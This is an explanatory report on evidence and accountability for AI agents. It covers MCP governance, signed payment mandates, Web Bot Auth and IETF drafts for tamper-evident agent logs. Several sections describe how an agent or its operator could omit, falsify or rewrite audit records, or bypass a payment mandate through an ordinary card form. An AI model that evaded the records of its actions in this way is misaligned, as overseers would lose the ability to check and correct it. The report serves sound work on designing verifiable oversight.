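Two lead maintainers, both at Anthropic, have the final say over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). David Soria Parra is one of its inventors, and Den Delimarsky, who moved to Anthropic from Microsoft, became the second lead in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol (2026)). Under MCP's governance rules, the lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification.

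The other six core maintainers include Clare Liguori of AWS, Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Paul Carleton of Anthropic. With Carleton, Anthropic employs at least three of the eight people with a vote. No company has a reserved seat. Membership belongs to the person, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization" (Model Context Protocol), so a maintainer who changes employers keeps the seat. The reasoning is fair, but no rule limits how many maintainers one company can employ.

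The foundation's members cannot vote to remove the veto. Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and the change then needs approval from both the Linux Foundation company that holds the project and two-thirds of the core maintainers.

Changes to the Model Context Protocol go through a written proposal, known as a SEP. Under the current guidelines, a working group or, exceptionally, the core maintainers must sponsor the proposal, and its author must show a working prototype. The core maintainers then vote over seven days, and the proposal needs a majority of all eight, or at least five votes, to pass. If the change affects how programs behave, someone must also write an automated test for it before the proposal becomes final. The maintainers publish the result of the vote. In December 2025, for example, they adopted a new procedure for proposals by eight votes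 to none in a poll on the chat service Discord (Model Context Protocol).

### A tracing proposal and an audit proposal

The "traceparent" field went through an earlier form of this process. In April 2025, Cole proposed in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* that the specification reserve three names for trace data. Several software kits already used these names, but MCP's naming rules called for a prefix. Cole warned that programmers who followed that rule and wrote "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" would find that their traces no longer connected with anyone else's. Marcelo Trylesinski sponsored the proposal, which reached final status and appeared in the May 2026 release candidate.

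Cole's proposal shows a limit to the maintainers' power, because programmers had settled on the names before the specification mentioned them. Cole's proposal also took far longer than Van Gent's proposal to deprecate logging, which reached the same release candidate in five weeks. Van Gent is a core maintainer, sponsored the proposal, and was writing up an idea from a core contributors' meeting. Two cases prove little about the whole process, but an outsider who wanted an audit field might expect a wait closer to Cole's.

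The proposal that comes closest to covering auditing, in draft since November 2025, would standardise interceptors, which are programs that check, alter or record messages between client and server. A company could then write one audit logger and use it with every MCP server it ran. *MCP interceptors* (2026), from WorkOS, a company that sells login software for MCP servers, explains that the sender would alter a message before recording it, while the receiver would record it before altering it. Both logs would therefore contain the message as it was sent, so an auditor could compare them.

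The draft's approach to recording is also wrong for an audit record, although it is right for telemetry. Recording would run in the background and never hold up a request, so if the logger failed, the email would still go out without a record.

According to MCP Hangar, whose developers make software of this kind, a refined text replaced the original proposal in April 2026, shortly after a working group formed. The group was preparing a sample audit logger (Model Context Protocol). But the 44 proposals the project listed as accepted or final in late October did not include interceptors, and none had "audit" in its title (Model Context Protocol).

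In their March 2026 roadmap, the maintainers named audit trails first among the problems that large companies ran into, but they expected most of the solutions to be optional extensions, so as not to make the protocol "heavier for everyone else" (Model Context Protocol). By August, most of the work on those problems had gone into authorisation (Model Context Protocol). None of the five priorities in the roadmap updated on 16 November covers audit trails, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer queue (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next release is due on 30 March 2027.

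One of the five priorities could still improve the records. The maintainers want a standard way for an agent to present its own identity or the authority a user has delegated to it, and they plan to coordinate this with IETF working groups. They are also discussing a signal that a person is present. If servers received both, they could log who made or authorized a request without a separate audit feature.

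### The foundation's case for neutral ownership

The foundation argues that a neutral owner keeps any one company from shaping the protocol to suit its own products. Nalley, who chairs its board and works at AWS, wants such technologies to develop in the open and not "under the proprietary control of a few companies". When the foundation launched, AWS said that developers can invest in MCP with more confidence if they know it will stay open.

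Contributors keep the copyright in their work and license the specification under terms that let anyone copy and change it. If Anthropic's employees blocked a field that everyone else wanted, the other companies could therefore publish their own version. They would have to persuade thousands of server developers to adopt it, so the threat is credible mainly if several large companies act together.

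Google's part in removing sessions is better evidence that Anthropic does not automatically get its way, since the change broke existing software and came largely from a competitor. The companies that pushed for it, however, run servers on a huge scale, and their engineers described its benefits as lower costs and simpler operation. Neutral ownership can stop one member from exploiting the others, but it gives less protection to someone outside the industry, such as a rejected job applicant who needs the logs to be easy to link.

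Nalley's example is MCP Apps, an extension for interactive displays that Anthropic and OpenAI developed together and launched in January 2026. Nalley credits MCP's move to the foundation with making the collaboration possible, but the project's list dates the MCP Apps proposal to 21 November 2025, eighteen days before the foundation was announced.

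## Signed agent actions in payments and on the web, 2025 to 2026

Shops, banks and websites can refuse an agent that arrives without the evidence they want, so they do not have to wait for MCP's maintainers to add a field. Large companies first introduced agent signatures in payments and on the web. Google announced a payment protocol that uses them in September 2025 and Visa followed in October, months before Stone and others published drafts for general-purpose signed records. The signatures can show that an agent had authority for one purchase, or that the holder of a particular key sent a web request, but they cover little else that the agent did.

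### What the buyer, the shop and the agent sign

Card payment systems are designed for a person who clicks "buy". Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with a mandate, a signed permission that others can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the April 2026 edition, defines two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that process the payment and covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and with which card.

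Suppose a buyer wants a limited-edition shoe and lets an agent order it while the buyer is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out these steps:

1. The agent drafts both mandates, with limits such as the product, the shop and the highest price.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen under the control of ordinary software with no language model, shows the drafts to the buyer. Once the buyer approves, it signs them with the buyer's key. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
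3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the order.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate, which contains the order's fingerprint.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card details, checks the payment mandate against the buyer's limits and releases a payment token.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the order and the limits, then requests payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order.
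7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

A buyer who is present approves the finished order directly, and the agent signs nothing.

The shop must not complete an order without a valid checkout mandate, much as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. If the shop refuses an order, it must return a receipt with an error code, which leaves evidence of the refusal. MCP has no equivalent. But if the shop also takes ordinary card payments, an agent with the buyer's card number could bypass the mandate check by filling in the usual web form.

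### A disputed $199 purchase

AP2's sample data describe a purchase like this one. The table adds an invented price limit of $200.

| Who signs | What the signed data contain |
|---|---|
| Buyer | One "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" from Demo Merchant, for at most $200, within one hour |
| Shop | Women's size 9, $199, returns within 30 days |
| Agent | Payment of $199 to Demo Merchant, with the fingerprint of the shop's order |
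| Payment processor and shop | Receipts showing whether the payment and the order succeeded |

The buyer complains to the bank that the limit was $150 and that the shoes should have been size 8.

If the bank has the payment mandates, it can settle the complaint about the limit. The limit is $200 and the charge is $199, so the agent stayed within it. If the shop had charged $249, the same comparison would show that the credential provider released the token when it should have refused.

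The size is harder to check, because the payment mandate holds only a fingerprint of the order, not the goods themselves. This protects the buyer's privacy, and AP2 also requires shops to sign orders by a method that includes a random element, so that nobody can identify a purchase by hashing likely orders. The bank therefore has to get the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent's operator, and AP2 does not yet provide an automatic way to request it. The bank then recomputes the order's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the payment mandate. If the two match, the shop has not changed the order since the sale. The bank also checks that each receipt contains the fingerprint of the right mandate.

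The order and the product code the buyer approved are both for size 9, but in the sample data the title beside that code is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the trusted surface showed the title but not the code, the buyer approved a size without seeing it. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", which overstates what they prove in such a case. The mandates also leave out the chat, so only the agent's operator can show whether the buyer typed 8 or 9. This puts the bank in much the same position as the investigator of the contract email.

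AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key on the buyer's behalf, and the sample mandate uses a key labeled "agent-provider-key-1". A bank that received such a mandate would be relying on the provider's claim that the buyer consented. AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the roles, so a firm whose agent made a mistake could also own the trusted surface and the wallet.

AP2 does not decide who bears the $199. It is meant only to provide evidence that "helps payment networks establish accountability and liability principles". Under ordinary card practice, if the bank reversed the charge, the shop would usually lose the money even though it sent exactly what the order specified. If the bank upheld the charge, the buyer could use the 30-day return policy, which the shop signed and cannot now deny. No AP2 rule would make the agent's operator pay. PayPal calls the mandates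 "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants, and in this case the shop has the best evidence of the three.

### What the agent did besides buying the shoes

The mandates would not show which other shops the agent looked at, whether a seller had paid to be recommended, or whether the agent had sent the buyer's home address to someone else. The current specification does not cover an agent passing the job to a second agent. AP2 also does not specify how long mandates and receipts must be kept.

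Even a duplicate purchase could look correct to each shop. Suppose the buyer approved two shops and the agent ordered the $199 shoes from both. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a mandate unless the previous attempt failed, but neither shop can see the other's order, and each would have a complete set of valid signatures. The credential provider could more easily notice that the agent was spending $398, if it tracks earlier payments under the same mandate.

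### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on the agent's identity. Visa keeps a registry of agents it has approved, and these agents sign their requests to the shop. The shop, or a company that delivers the shop's web pages, checks the signature against the registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's guide for merchants, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, explains this check but contains no rule on who pays when an approved agent buys the wrong thing.

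In Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, Mastercard registers an agent and issues a token, a substitute card number the agent uses on the consumer's behalf. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, a payment processor such as Stripe issues a token that works for one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop remains the seller and handles refunds and disputed charges.

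| Scheme | Who issues the credential | Who keeps the record | Who bears a loss | Who holds the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A credential provider, such as a wallet | Shop and agent's operator (order); payment companies and agent's operator (payment) | Left to the payment networks | Contributed to the FIDO Alliance |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves the agent, which signs with its own key | The shop, or the company that checks signatures for it | No new rule, so existing card rules | Visa |
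| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Mastercard and the buyer's bank | Existing card rules | Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment processor, such as Stripe | The shop and its processor | Usually the shop, as with its other sales | OpenAI and Stripe |

AP2 gives a bank the most to check because its mandates include the buyer's limits. A signature from a Visa-approved agent identifies the agent to a shop, which helps against impostors but would not settle a dispute over order details such as shoe size.

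Only some of this work has moved to a neutral body. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its passwordless sign-in standards, announced that it would develop specifications for agent payments. FIDO Alliance (2026) listed two starting contributions, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, but not Visa's protocol or the one from OpenAI and Stripe. Verifiable Intent is an AP2-compatible framework, developed with Google, that lets users authorise and control what agents do for them. Visa has promised to align its protocol with the work of the IETF and other standards bodies, but the first version applied only to Visa's own network, as Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reported.

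Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a new group on agent authentication (FIDO Alliance). Visa and OpenAI help lead the shared effort while keeping their own protocols. Nawrocki (2026) observed in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay embedded in the field.

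### How an agent signs a web request

Visa built its protocol on a more general scheme, Web Bot Auth, which lets any automated program identify itself to a website. Sites usually recognise such programs by their network address and the name they give. Anyone can fake the name, and a network address may belong to a cloud company that rents machines to many customers.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the replacement. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests under HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. If the manufacturer's office agent looked up prices on a supplier's website, the request might be:

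```
GET /prices/bolts
Host: supplier.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://office-agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796032961; expires=1796033261;
                 keyid="ba3e64=="; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:(signature):
```

The supplier's site fetches the list of keys from a fixed location at the address in "Signature-Agent", picks the key that matches "keyid", and checks the signature and the expiry time. It can keep a copy of the list for later requests.

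If the check succeeds, the supplier knows that someone with a key from that address signed the message. Meunier and Major warn that this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. Operators must not tie a key to an individual, so the supplier's log would not identify the employee. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes end-user authentication. It also excludes interfaces meant for programs instead of people, so the agent's MCP call to the mail server would be out of scope.

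In the example, the signature covers the supplier's domain ("@authority") and the agent's address, but not the page or the body of the request. Anyone who copied these headers could use them for a different page on the same site until they expired five minutes later. If the agent had submitted an order for 100 bolts, the supplier could change the figure in its log to 1,000 and the signature would still be valid. Agents can also sign the page and a fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major explained in their August draft that the fingerprint is optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory one would make every agent hold a whole body in memory before sending it. This is reasonable for recognising visitors, but a site that wants evidence of an order has to ask agents to sign the page and the fingerprint too.

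### The working group's slow start

The IETF approved a Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. At its first meeting, twelve days later, several participants questioned what problem the group was meant to solve, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. One chair, David Schinazi, said the chairs had perhaps "jumped the gun", according to the IETF (2025) meeting notes.

The charter called for the authentication standard to go to the IETF's steering group by April 2026. Instead, the working group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September, and the text can still change a great deal before approval.

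Companies began using signed agent requests before the standard was finished. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures. American Express also planned to use the scheme, according to Digital Transactions. Figures for actual use are much harder to find. Cloudflare expects agents that developers build with its toolkit to be able to shop at "millions of merchants", but that figure measures how many shops agents could reach, not how much they buy. The August draft lists 14 implementations that sign or check requests, without showing how much traffic they handle. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that Mastercard had completed agent-led transactions in Australia and New Zealand by April 2026.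 Mastercard's Agent Pay therefore works in practice, but these transactions are little guide to how many people use it.

### Cloudflare as author and gatekeeper

Cloudflare delivers and protects web pages for other companies, and its customers ask it to block some automated visitors and allow others. Thibault Meunier, the draft's first author, works there. Six of the 14 implementations are in Cloudflare's code repository. Cloudflare employees and a colleague from Amazon also wrote a companion draft on registries of agents, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026). Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* presents Web Bot Auth as the foundation of the company's work with Visa and Mastercard. Cloudflare therefore helps write the format and also runs a service that can admit or block visitors based on their signatures.

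At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor objected that if sites and unwanted bots kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the main effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial firms to manage and was more concerned about independent groups with little money. Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks the prices a shop offers to anonymous visitors. If it has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Mark Nottingham, who supported the work, accepted that reputation would build up over time and could concentrate the market in a few bots.

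Meunier replied that the draft was also meant to give bots fair access. The text partly supports this. Anyone can publish a key without asking permission, and an agent needs no earlier relationship with the site. The August draft adds that a missing signature gives a site no grounds to treat a visitor differently.

These points are a better reply to the complaint about the format than to the complaint about lists. A small developer can sign every request correctly and still be missing from Visa's registry or a website's list of approved agents, and the draft leaves those decisions to their operators. The working group also weakened its safeguard while drafting its charter. An earlier *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of automated programs. The version in the IETF's *WG Review Announcement* (2025) promises only to consider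 the extra burden, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a different design, in which a bot registers with an organisation that checks whether it meets a published policy, such as having a registered company as its operator. The bot can then prove to a website that it is approved without revealing which bot it is. The site can still limit how many requests each bot makes, but it cannot use the credential to single one out. Small developers would still need an approving organisation to accept them, and websites would choose which organisations to trust.

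Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the design also gives up the ability to list individual bots and audit their behaviour. A housing website could not use the credential to block a bot that was checking it for discrimination, but nor could an investigator use it to identify a bot that had copied tenants' personal details from the site.

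## Drafts for tamper-evident agent records and what they can prove, 2026

The signatures that shops and websites ask for each cover a single purchase or web request. In 2026 engineers posted several Internet-Drafts for formats meant to record everything an agent does and let outsiders detect tampering. Once someone outside the company keeping the record has a copy of an entry's fingerprint, these formats make it very hard to change the entry unnoticed. They do much less to show that the company recorded every action, or that a person approved a given action.

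Four of the five main drafts are individual drafts, so they have no standing as standards. By September 2026, a working group had adopted the fifth, AIMS, as a document to develop, but the group can still rewrite or drop it.

### The contract email as a signed entry

Suppose the office agent sent the contract to a competitor instead of the lawyer. In the August revision of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, the entry for that email would look roughly like this, with shortened identifiers and invented fingerprints:

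```
record_id:         rec-3
timestamp:         2026-11-30T10:02:41Z
agent_id:          urn:agent:office-agent-4
agent_version:     2.3.0
session_id:        sess-31
action_type:       tool_call
action_detail:     tool_name: send_message
                   parameters_hash: 5c8e
outcome:           success
trust_level:       L1
record_phase:      post_execution
parent_record_id:  rec-2
prev_hash:         b20c
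signature:         (signature)
```

The signature is optional and the other twelve fields are mandatory. "L1" means the agent has its own key but no outside authority vouches for it. The address and the attachment appear only as a fingerprint because Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log.

The company now wants the log to point to the lawyer. It replaces 5c8e with 77d0, the fingerprint of the same call with the lawyer's address. The next entry still holds e45a, the fingerprint of the original entry 3. What a checker finds depends on how much else the company changes:

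| What the company does | Signature on entry 3 | Link to the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the fingerprint of the parameters | Fails | Fails |
| Also signs entry 3 again | Passes | Fails |
| Also recomputes and signs every later entry | Passes | Passes |
| Leaves the email out of the log from the start | No entry to check | Passes |

An outside copy of a later fingerprint would expose a complete rewrite of the log. Sharif recommends keeping each session's closing fingerprint in a separate append-only system and allows companies to get timestamps from an outside service, but requires neither. Checking the log alone cannot reveal an email that the company never recorded.

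Deletion creates another weak point. Data protection law can require a company to erase personal data, so Sharif lets it replace an entry with a "tombstone", a notice that keeps the entry's identifier, time and old fingerprint. Checking software can then accept the broken link because the old fingerprint still matches. The tombstone shows that an entry was deleted, but neither the link nor the old signature covers the tombstone's text, so the company could misstate what kind of action the entry recorded.

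If entry 3 survives, an investigator can test its fingerprint by hashing the call with the lawyer's address, then with the competitor's, and seeing which produces 5c8e. This works only if the investigator hashes exactly the same bytes as the original software did, and Sharif does not specify how software should lay out the parameters before hashing them. If the company has deleted the original call, a stray space in the reconstructed version could prevent the correct address from matching.

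Sharif's March version had no field showing whether the company wrote an entry before or after the action, so a log could report a policy check that never stopped anything. The August revision requires refusals to carry the label "pre_execution". It also requires systems that are high-risk under the AI Act to record two entries for each message or payment, one with the decision beforehand and one with the result. If the program crashed while sending an email, the first entry would survive, but an OpenTelemetry span might not. But the recording software fills in the "pre_execution" label, so an auditor would need an outside timestamp to confirm it.

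At higher trust levels, Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the entries, arguing that it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". But that component may be a gateway run by employees of the company whose agent made the mistake. Sharif also has an interest in MCPS, a related draft that gives agents signed identity documents called Agent Passports. The audit format takes its trust levels from MCPS, and Sharif recommends signing with the passport's key, so wider use of the format would encourage use of the passports.

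The draft's legal claims need checking, because it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, although both concern logging. It also gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the revision came out almost four weeks after the Omnibus postponed them.

### A signed transcript

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format that keeps the content Sharif leaves out. It records the user's messages, the model's answers, each tool call with its inputs, each result, the model's reasoning where the provider reveals it, and events such as a change of permissions. An investigator could read the competitor's address in the tool call and perhaps find the file the agent took it from.

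The drawback is that the record is full of confidential material, which may include passwords that someone pasted into the chat. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so an auditor needs their cooperation to read it.

The recording software signs the whole record when the conversation ends, or at set checkpoints. Until then, anyone with access can edit it without leaving a trace, so the record of a week-long run without checkpoints would be unprotected all week. The signature doesn't cover the summary of the vendor, session and times that is packaged with the record, so a careful auditor would take those facts from the record itself.

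A signer can later claim that someone stole the key, or dispute the time of signing. Birkholz and colleagues therefore suggest registering records with an outside transparency service. They concede that "an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries". An optional field names the recording tool, which helps a reader decide how far to trust it, but nothing requires another party to run that tool.

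### An outside custodian and its receipts

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF working group's design for registering signed statements in a transparency log. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the design to agents. The operator signs a record of each "material action" and sends it to a custodian. The custodian checks the record, adds it to an append-only chain and returns a signed receipt. The custodian must be independent of the operator and have no financial or operational interest in what the agent does.

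Two fingerprints hold each record in place:

```
content_hash = SHA-256(record)
chain_hash   = SHA-256(content_hash || previous chain_hash
                       || time of action || agent's identifier)
```

An auditor then makes four checks:

1. The record still produces the content fingerprint.
2. The four pieces still produce the chain fingerprint.
3. The operator's signature is valid.
4. The record's number is one higher than the number before it.

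If the manufacturer replaced the address's fingerprint in its own copy, the first check would fail. If it recomputed and re-signed the entire chain, the new chain would pass all four checks but would not match the custodian's copy or any outsider's receipt. The custodian's copy therefore makes it possible to detect a complete rewrite, which Sharif's mandatory checks miss.

Emirdag calls the fourth check "sequence completeness", but it detects only some omissions. If the operator submits records 7 and 9, the gap shows that it withheld record 8. But an email that the operator never recorded has no number, so the next recorded action becomes number 8 and there is no gap. Emirdag also allows the custodian to number records as they arrive, in which case even a withheld record leaves no gap.

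The operator also decides which actions are material. The definition covers payments, contracts, regulated data, decisions that affect people's rights, and commitments to outside systems that are hard to undo. Emirdag recommends including anything with visible outside effects, which would cover the contract email. However, the custodian cannot check how the operator applied the definition to actions it never submitted. If the operator and custodian collude, they can invent or suppress any record.

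The record format comes from a specification published by the company Veridic. The draft describes firms that use AI for credit scoring and insurance pricing as "the primary institutional demand" for custody, so it outlines a market for custodians as well as a format. An operator would probably choose and pay its own custodian, as companies do with financial auditors, which would make it hard for the custodian to be completely independent financially.

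### Seven audit fields and the status of a click

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) described AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, in June. AIMS combines existing identity standards and does not define its own log format. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites the September version as a draft of the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with identities for software. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. AIMS gives the decisive role to the permission server, which is the kind of login and access-control product that Okta and Ping Identity sell.

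The draft requires audit logs to cover at least seven items. For the contract email, with invented values, they might be:

```
agent:                office-agent-4, identity verified
acting for:           user-17
resource:             mail gateway
action and decision:  send message, allowed
time and reference:   2026-11-30T10:02:39Z, trace-31
risk state:           agent's software unchanged
remedy or revocation: none
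```

The list includes the user and the permission decision, which many ordinary logs lack. It omits the recipient, so a log with all seven items could not settle the dispute over the address. AIMS also requires the records to be tamper-evident but leaves the method to each company.

The draft is stricter about approval. An agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization", so an employee's click in the chat window isn't enough. The software has to turn the click into a grant, a permission that the permission server issues and can later confirm. In one method, the server sends the question to an app on the employee's phone, bypassing the agent's software, which displays the question and carries the answer when an MCP server asks for approval.

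Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such messages fits poorly when an agent needs approval partway through a task. In the contract example, the agent found the file first and then needed permission to send it.

### A record from each side

A chain of agents makes it harder to find out who made a mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To know whom to ask for a refund, the user needs records that can be linked across all three companies.

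Their architecture provides for four kinds of record. Interaction records hold the user's requests and approvals, action records hold what the software did, delegation records show one agent passing authority to another, and authorization transition records show changes in what an agent may do. If the employee's approval gave the office agent permission to send mail, the last kind might read:

```
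type:            authorization_transition
previous_state:  files.read
new_state:       files.read, email.send
trigger:         user_approval
actor:           user-17
```

An auditor could replay such records to find out what the agent was allowed to do at 10:02:41. This record shows permission to send email in general, but not specifically to the competitor. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording the dialogue with the user in the conversation format by Birkholz and colleagues, so the transcript might contain the missing address.

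The outside service's record is the strongest evidence, because it describes the request that reached the service and not the agent's account of it. Collecting such records reduces privacy, because every service can learn from the identifiers sent with a request who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the shared identifier for the auditor or giving each service a different one, though the second option would make the records harder to join.

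### What makes a claim checkable

Companies tend to make claims about their agents in general terms, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao, who also worked on the paper by Nian and colleagues, extends its analysis of single actions to claims of this kind. A claim is auditable, in Zhao's definition, if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
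- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding the result

Zhao adapts this test from professional assurance work, in which accountants ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails the test, and no one needs to examine the logs to see that.

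A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao illustrates the method with a constructed case, without running an agent. A firm's document agent sends emails during March 2026. Policy P-7, version 3, requires each external email with an attachment to fall within a grant that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor receives logs from the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway, and considers five pieces of evidence:

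| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings allow email to any domain and include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| For email tx-19, all three logs agree, and the server recorded an approval three seconds before sending | This email complied |
| For email tx-23, the agent's log shows a click and the gateway delivered the message, but the server's complete log has no grant | Claim contradicted |
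| For email tx-31, the agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email is undecidable |
| The gateway lists four emails, while the agent's signed and valid chain lists three | The fourth email is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The claim about tx-23 fails because P-7 requires a grant from the server. This is a severe result, since someone apparently clicked "yes" and the firm's original statement might be true in the everyday sense. The firm could have written a policy that accepted clicks, but the agent's own software recorded the click, so the auditor would be relying on a record made by the party under examination. Even a proper grant would not show what the person understood.

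The verdict for tx-31 has the opposite problem, because losing an hour of logs lets the firm avoid a finding that the email broke its policy. Zhao proposes that the auditor report the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened.

### Why a signed log cannot prove itself complete

Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim such as the one about March. Evidence from outside the audited party must rule out unrecorded violations, usually through an independent record of each action. Approval must cover the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient and attachment. The auditor must also test completeness separately from integrity.

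Zhao proves that these conditions are necessary within a simple model. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but does not invent any, and independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems. A rule is sound if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted".

The proofs compare two possible histories in which the agent's log is identical. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails in March and logged all three. In the second, it also sent a fourth that nobody approved and left it out of the log. A rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

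Signatures do not help distinguish the two histories, because the agent signs the same three entries in both. The entries form the same hash chain, and an outside custodian who receives them issues the same receipts. Telling the histories apart requires a record that would differ between them, such as the gateway's list of four emails.

The same argument applies to approval. In one history the employee clicked "yes", and in the other nobody did but the agent's software logged a click. An auditor cannot tell the two histories apart without an independent record of the approval and the recipient.

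Contradicting a claim is easier, because one unapproved email is enough if the auditor has a complete log of grants. This argument depends more on the assumption that the audited party never invents actions, since a false entry could make a compliant agent look guilty. The impossibility results would hold without that assumption, because invented entries only add histories that the auditor has to rule out.

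The proofs demand more certainty than most investigations do. A sound rule must never be wrong in any possible history, whereas courts weigh probabilities and financial auditors work from samples. Zhao does not consider sampling or how much individual errors matter. A signed log that fails the conditions can still be persuasive evidence, particularly when an entry harms the company's own case, but it cannot by itself establish that the company had no violations.

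### The five drafts under Zhao's conditions

None of the drafts requires everything that an auditor would need to support the March claim:

| Draft | Independent record of actions | Approval tied to recipient and attachment | Test of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif) | Recommended at higher trust levels, but the operator may run the recorder | Not required, and inputs appear only as fingerprints | None against an outside record |
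| Conversation records (Birkholz and colleagues) | Not required | Inputs in full, but no dedicated field for a grant | None |
| SCITT profile (Emirdag) | The custodian is independent but receives only what the operator submits | Optional permission data, with inputs as fingerprints | Finds some withheld records, but not actions that nobody recorded |
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | Not required for each action | Approval must become a grant, but the required log fields omit both details | Recommends matching events across systems |
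| Audit architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Yes, from the outside service | Records approval and scope, but neither detail in the samples | Comparison of the service's records with the agent's |

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft comes closest on independence and completeness, but it is an outline with placeholder field names. AIMS comes closest on approval. A company could combine them by having the permission server issue a grant for one recipient and one attachment while the mail gateway keeps its own list of deliveries. Zhao's March case has essentially this arrangement.

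Zhao recommends adding the exact details of an action to AIMS's minimum fields. Standards should also require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's. In the March case, the second writers are other teams at the same firm. A manager checking on the agent's team might accept that, but a customer suing the firm would have reason to want a second writer from outside the firm.

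### Overhead and detection in prototypes

An experiment that Zhao cites gives the proofs some practical support. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues (2026) introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the result is what one would expect from Zhao's argument, because a chain protects whatever entries the software supplies, including false ones.

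In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype that makes later changes to its records detectable with little overhead. It records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and where the agent's information, code and authority came from. Birkholz and colleagues include the model's reasoning, but this prototype leaves it out, partly because reasoning varies between models and partly because providers may prohibit logging it.

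The recorder links the events in a hash chain, groups them into batches with a Merkle tree, and publishes one 32-byte fingerprint per batch on a public blockchain. Someone who receives an event and its proof can check them against the blockchain without trusting the operator. The researchers ran five versions of the system on artificial workloads, adding one layer of protection at a time, and also measured overhead on real traces from a coding agent.

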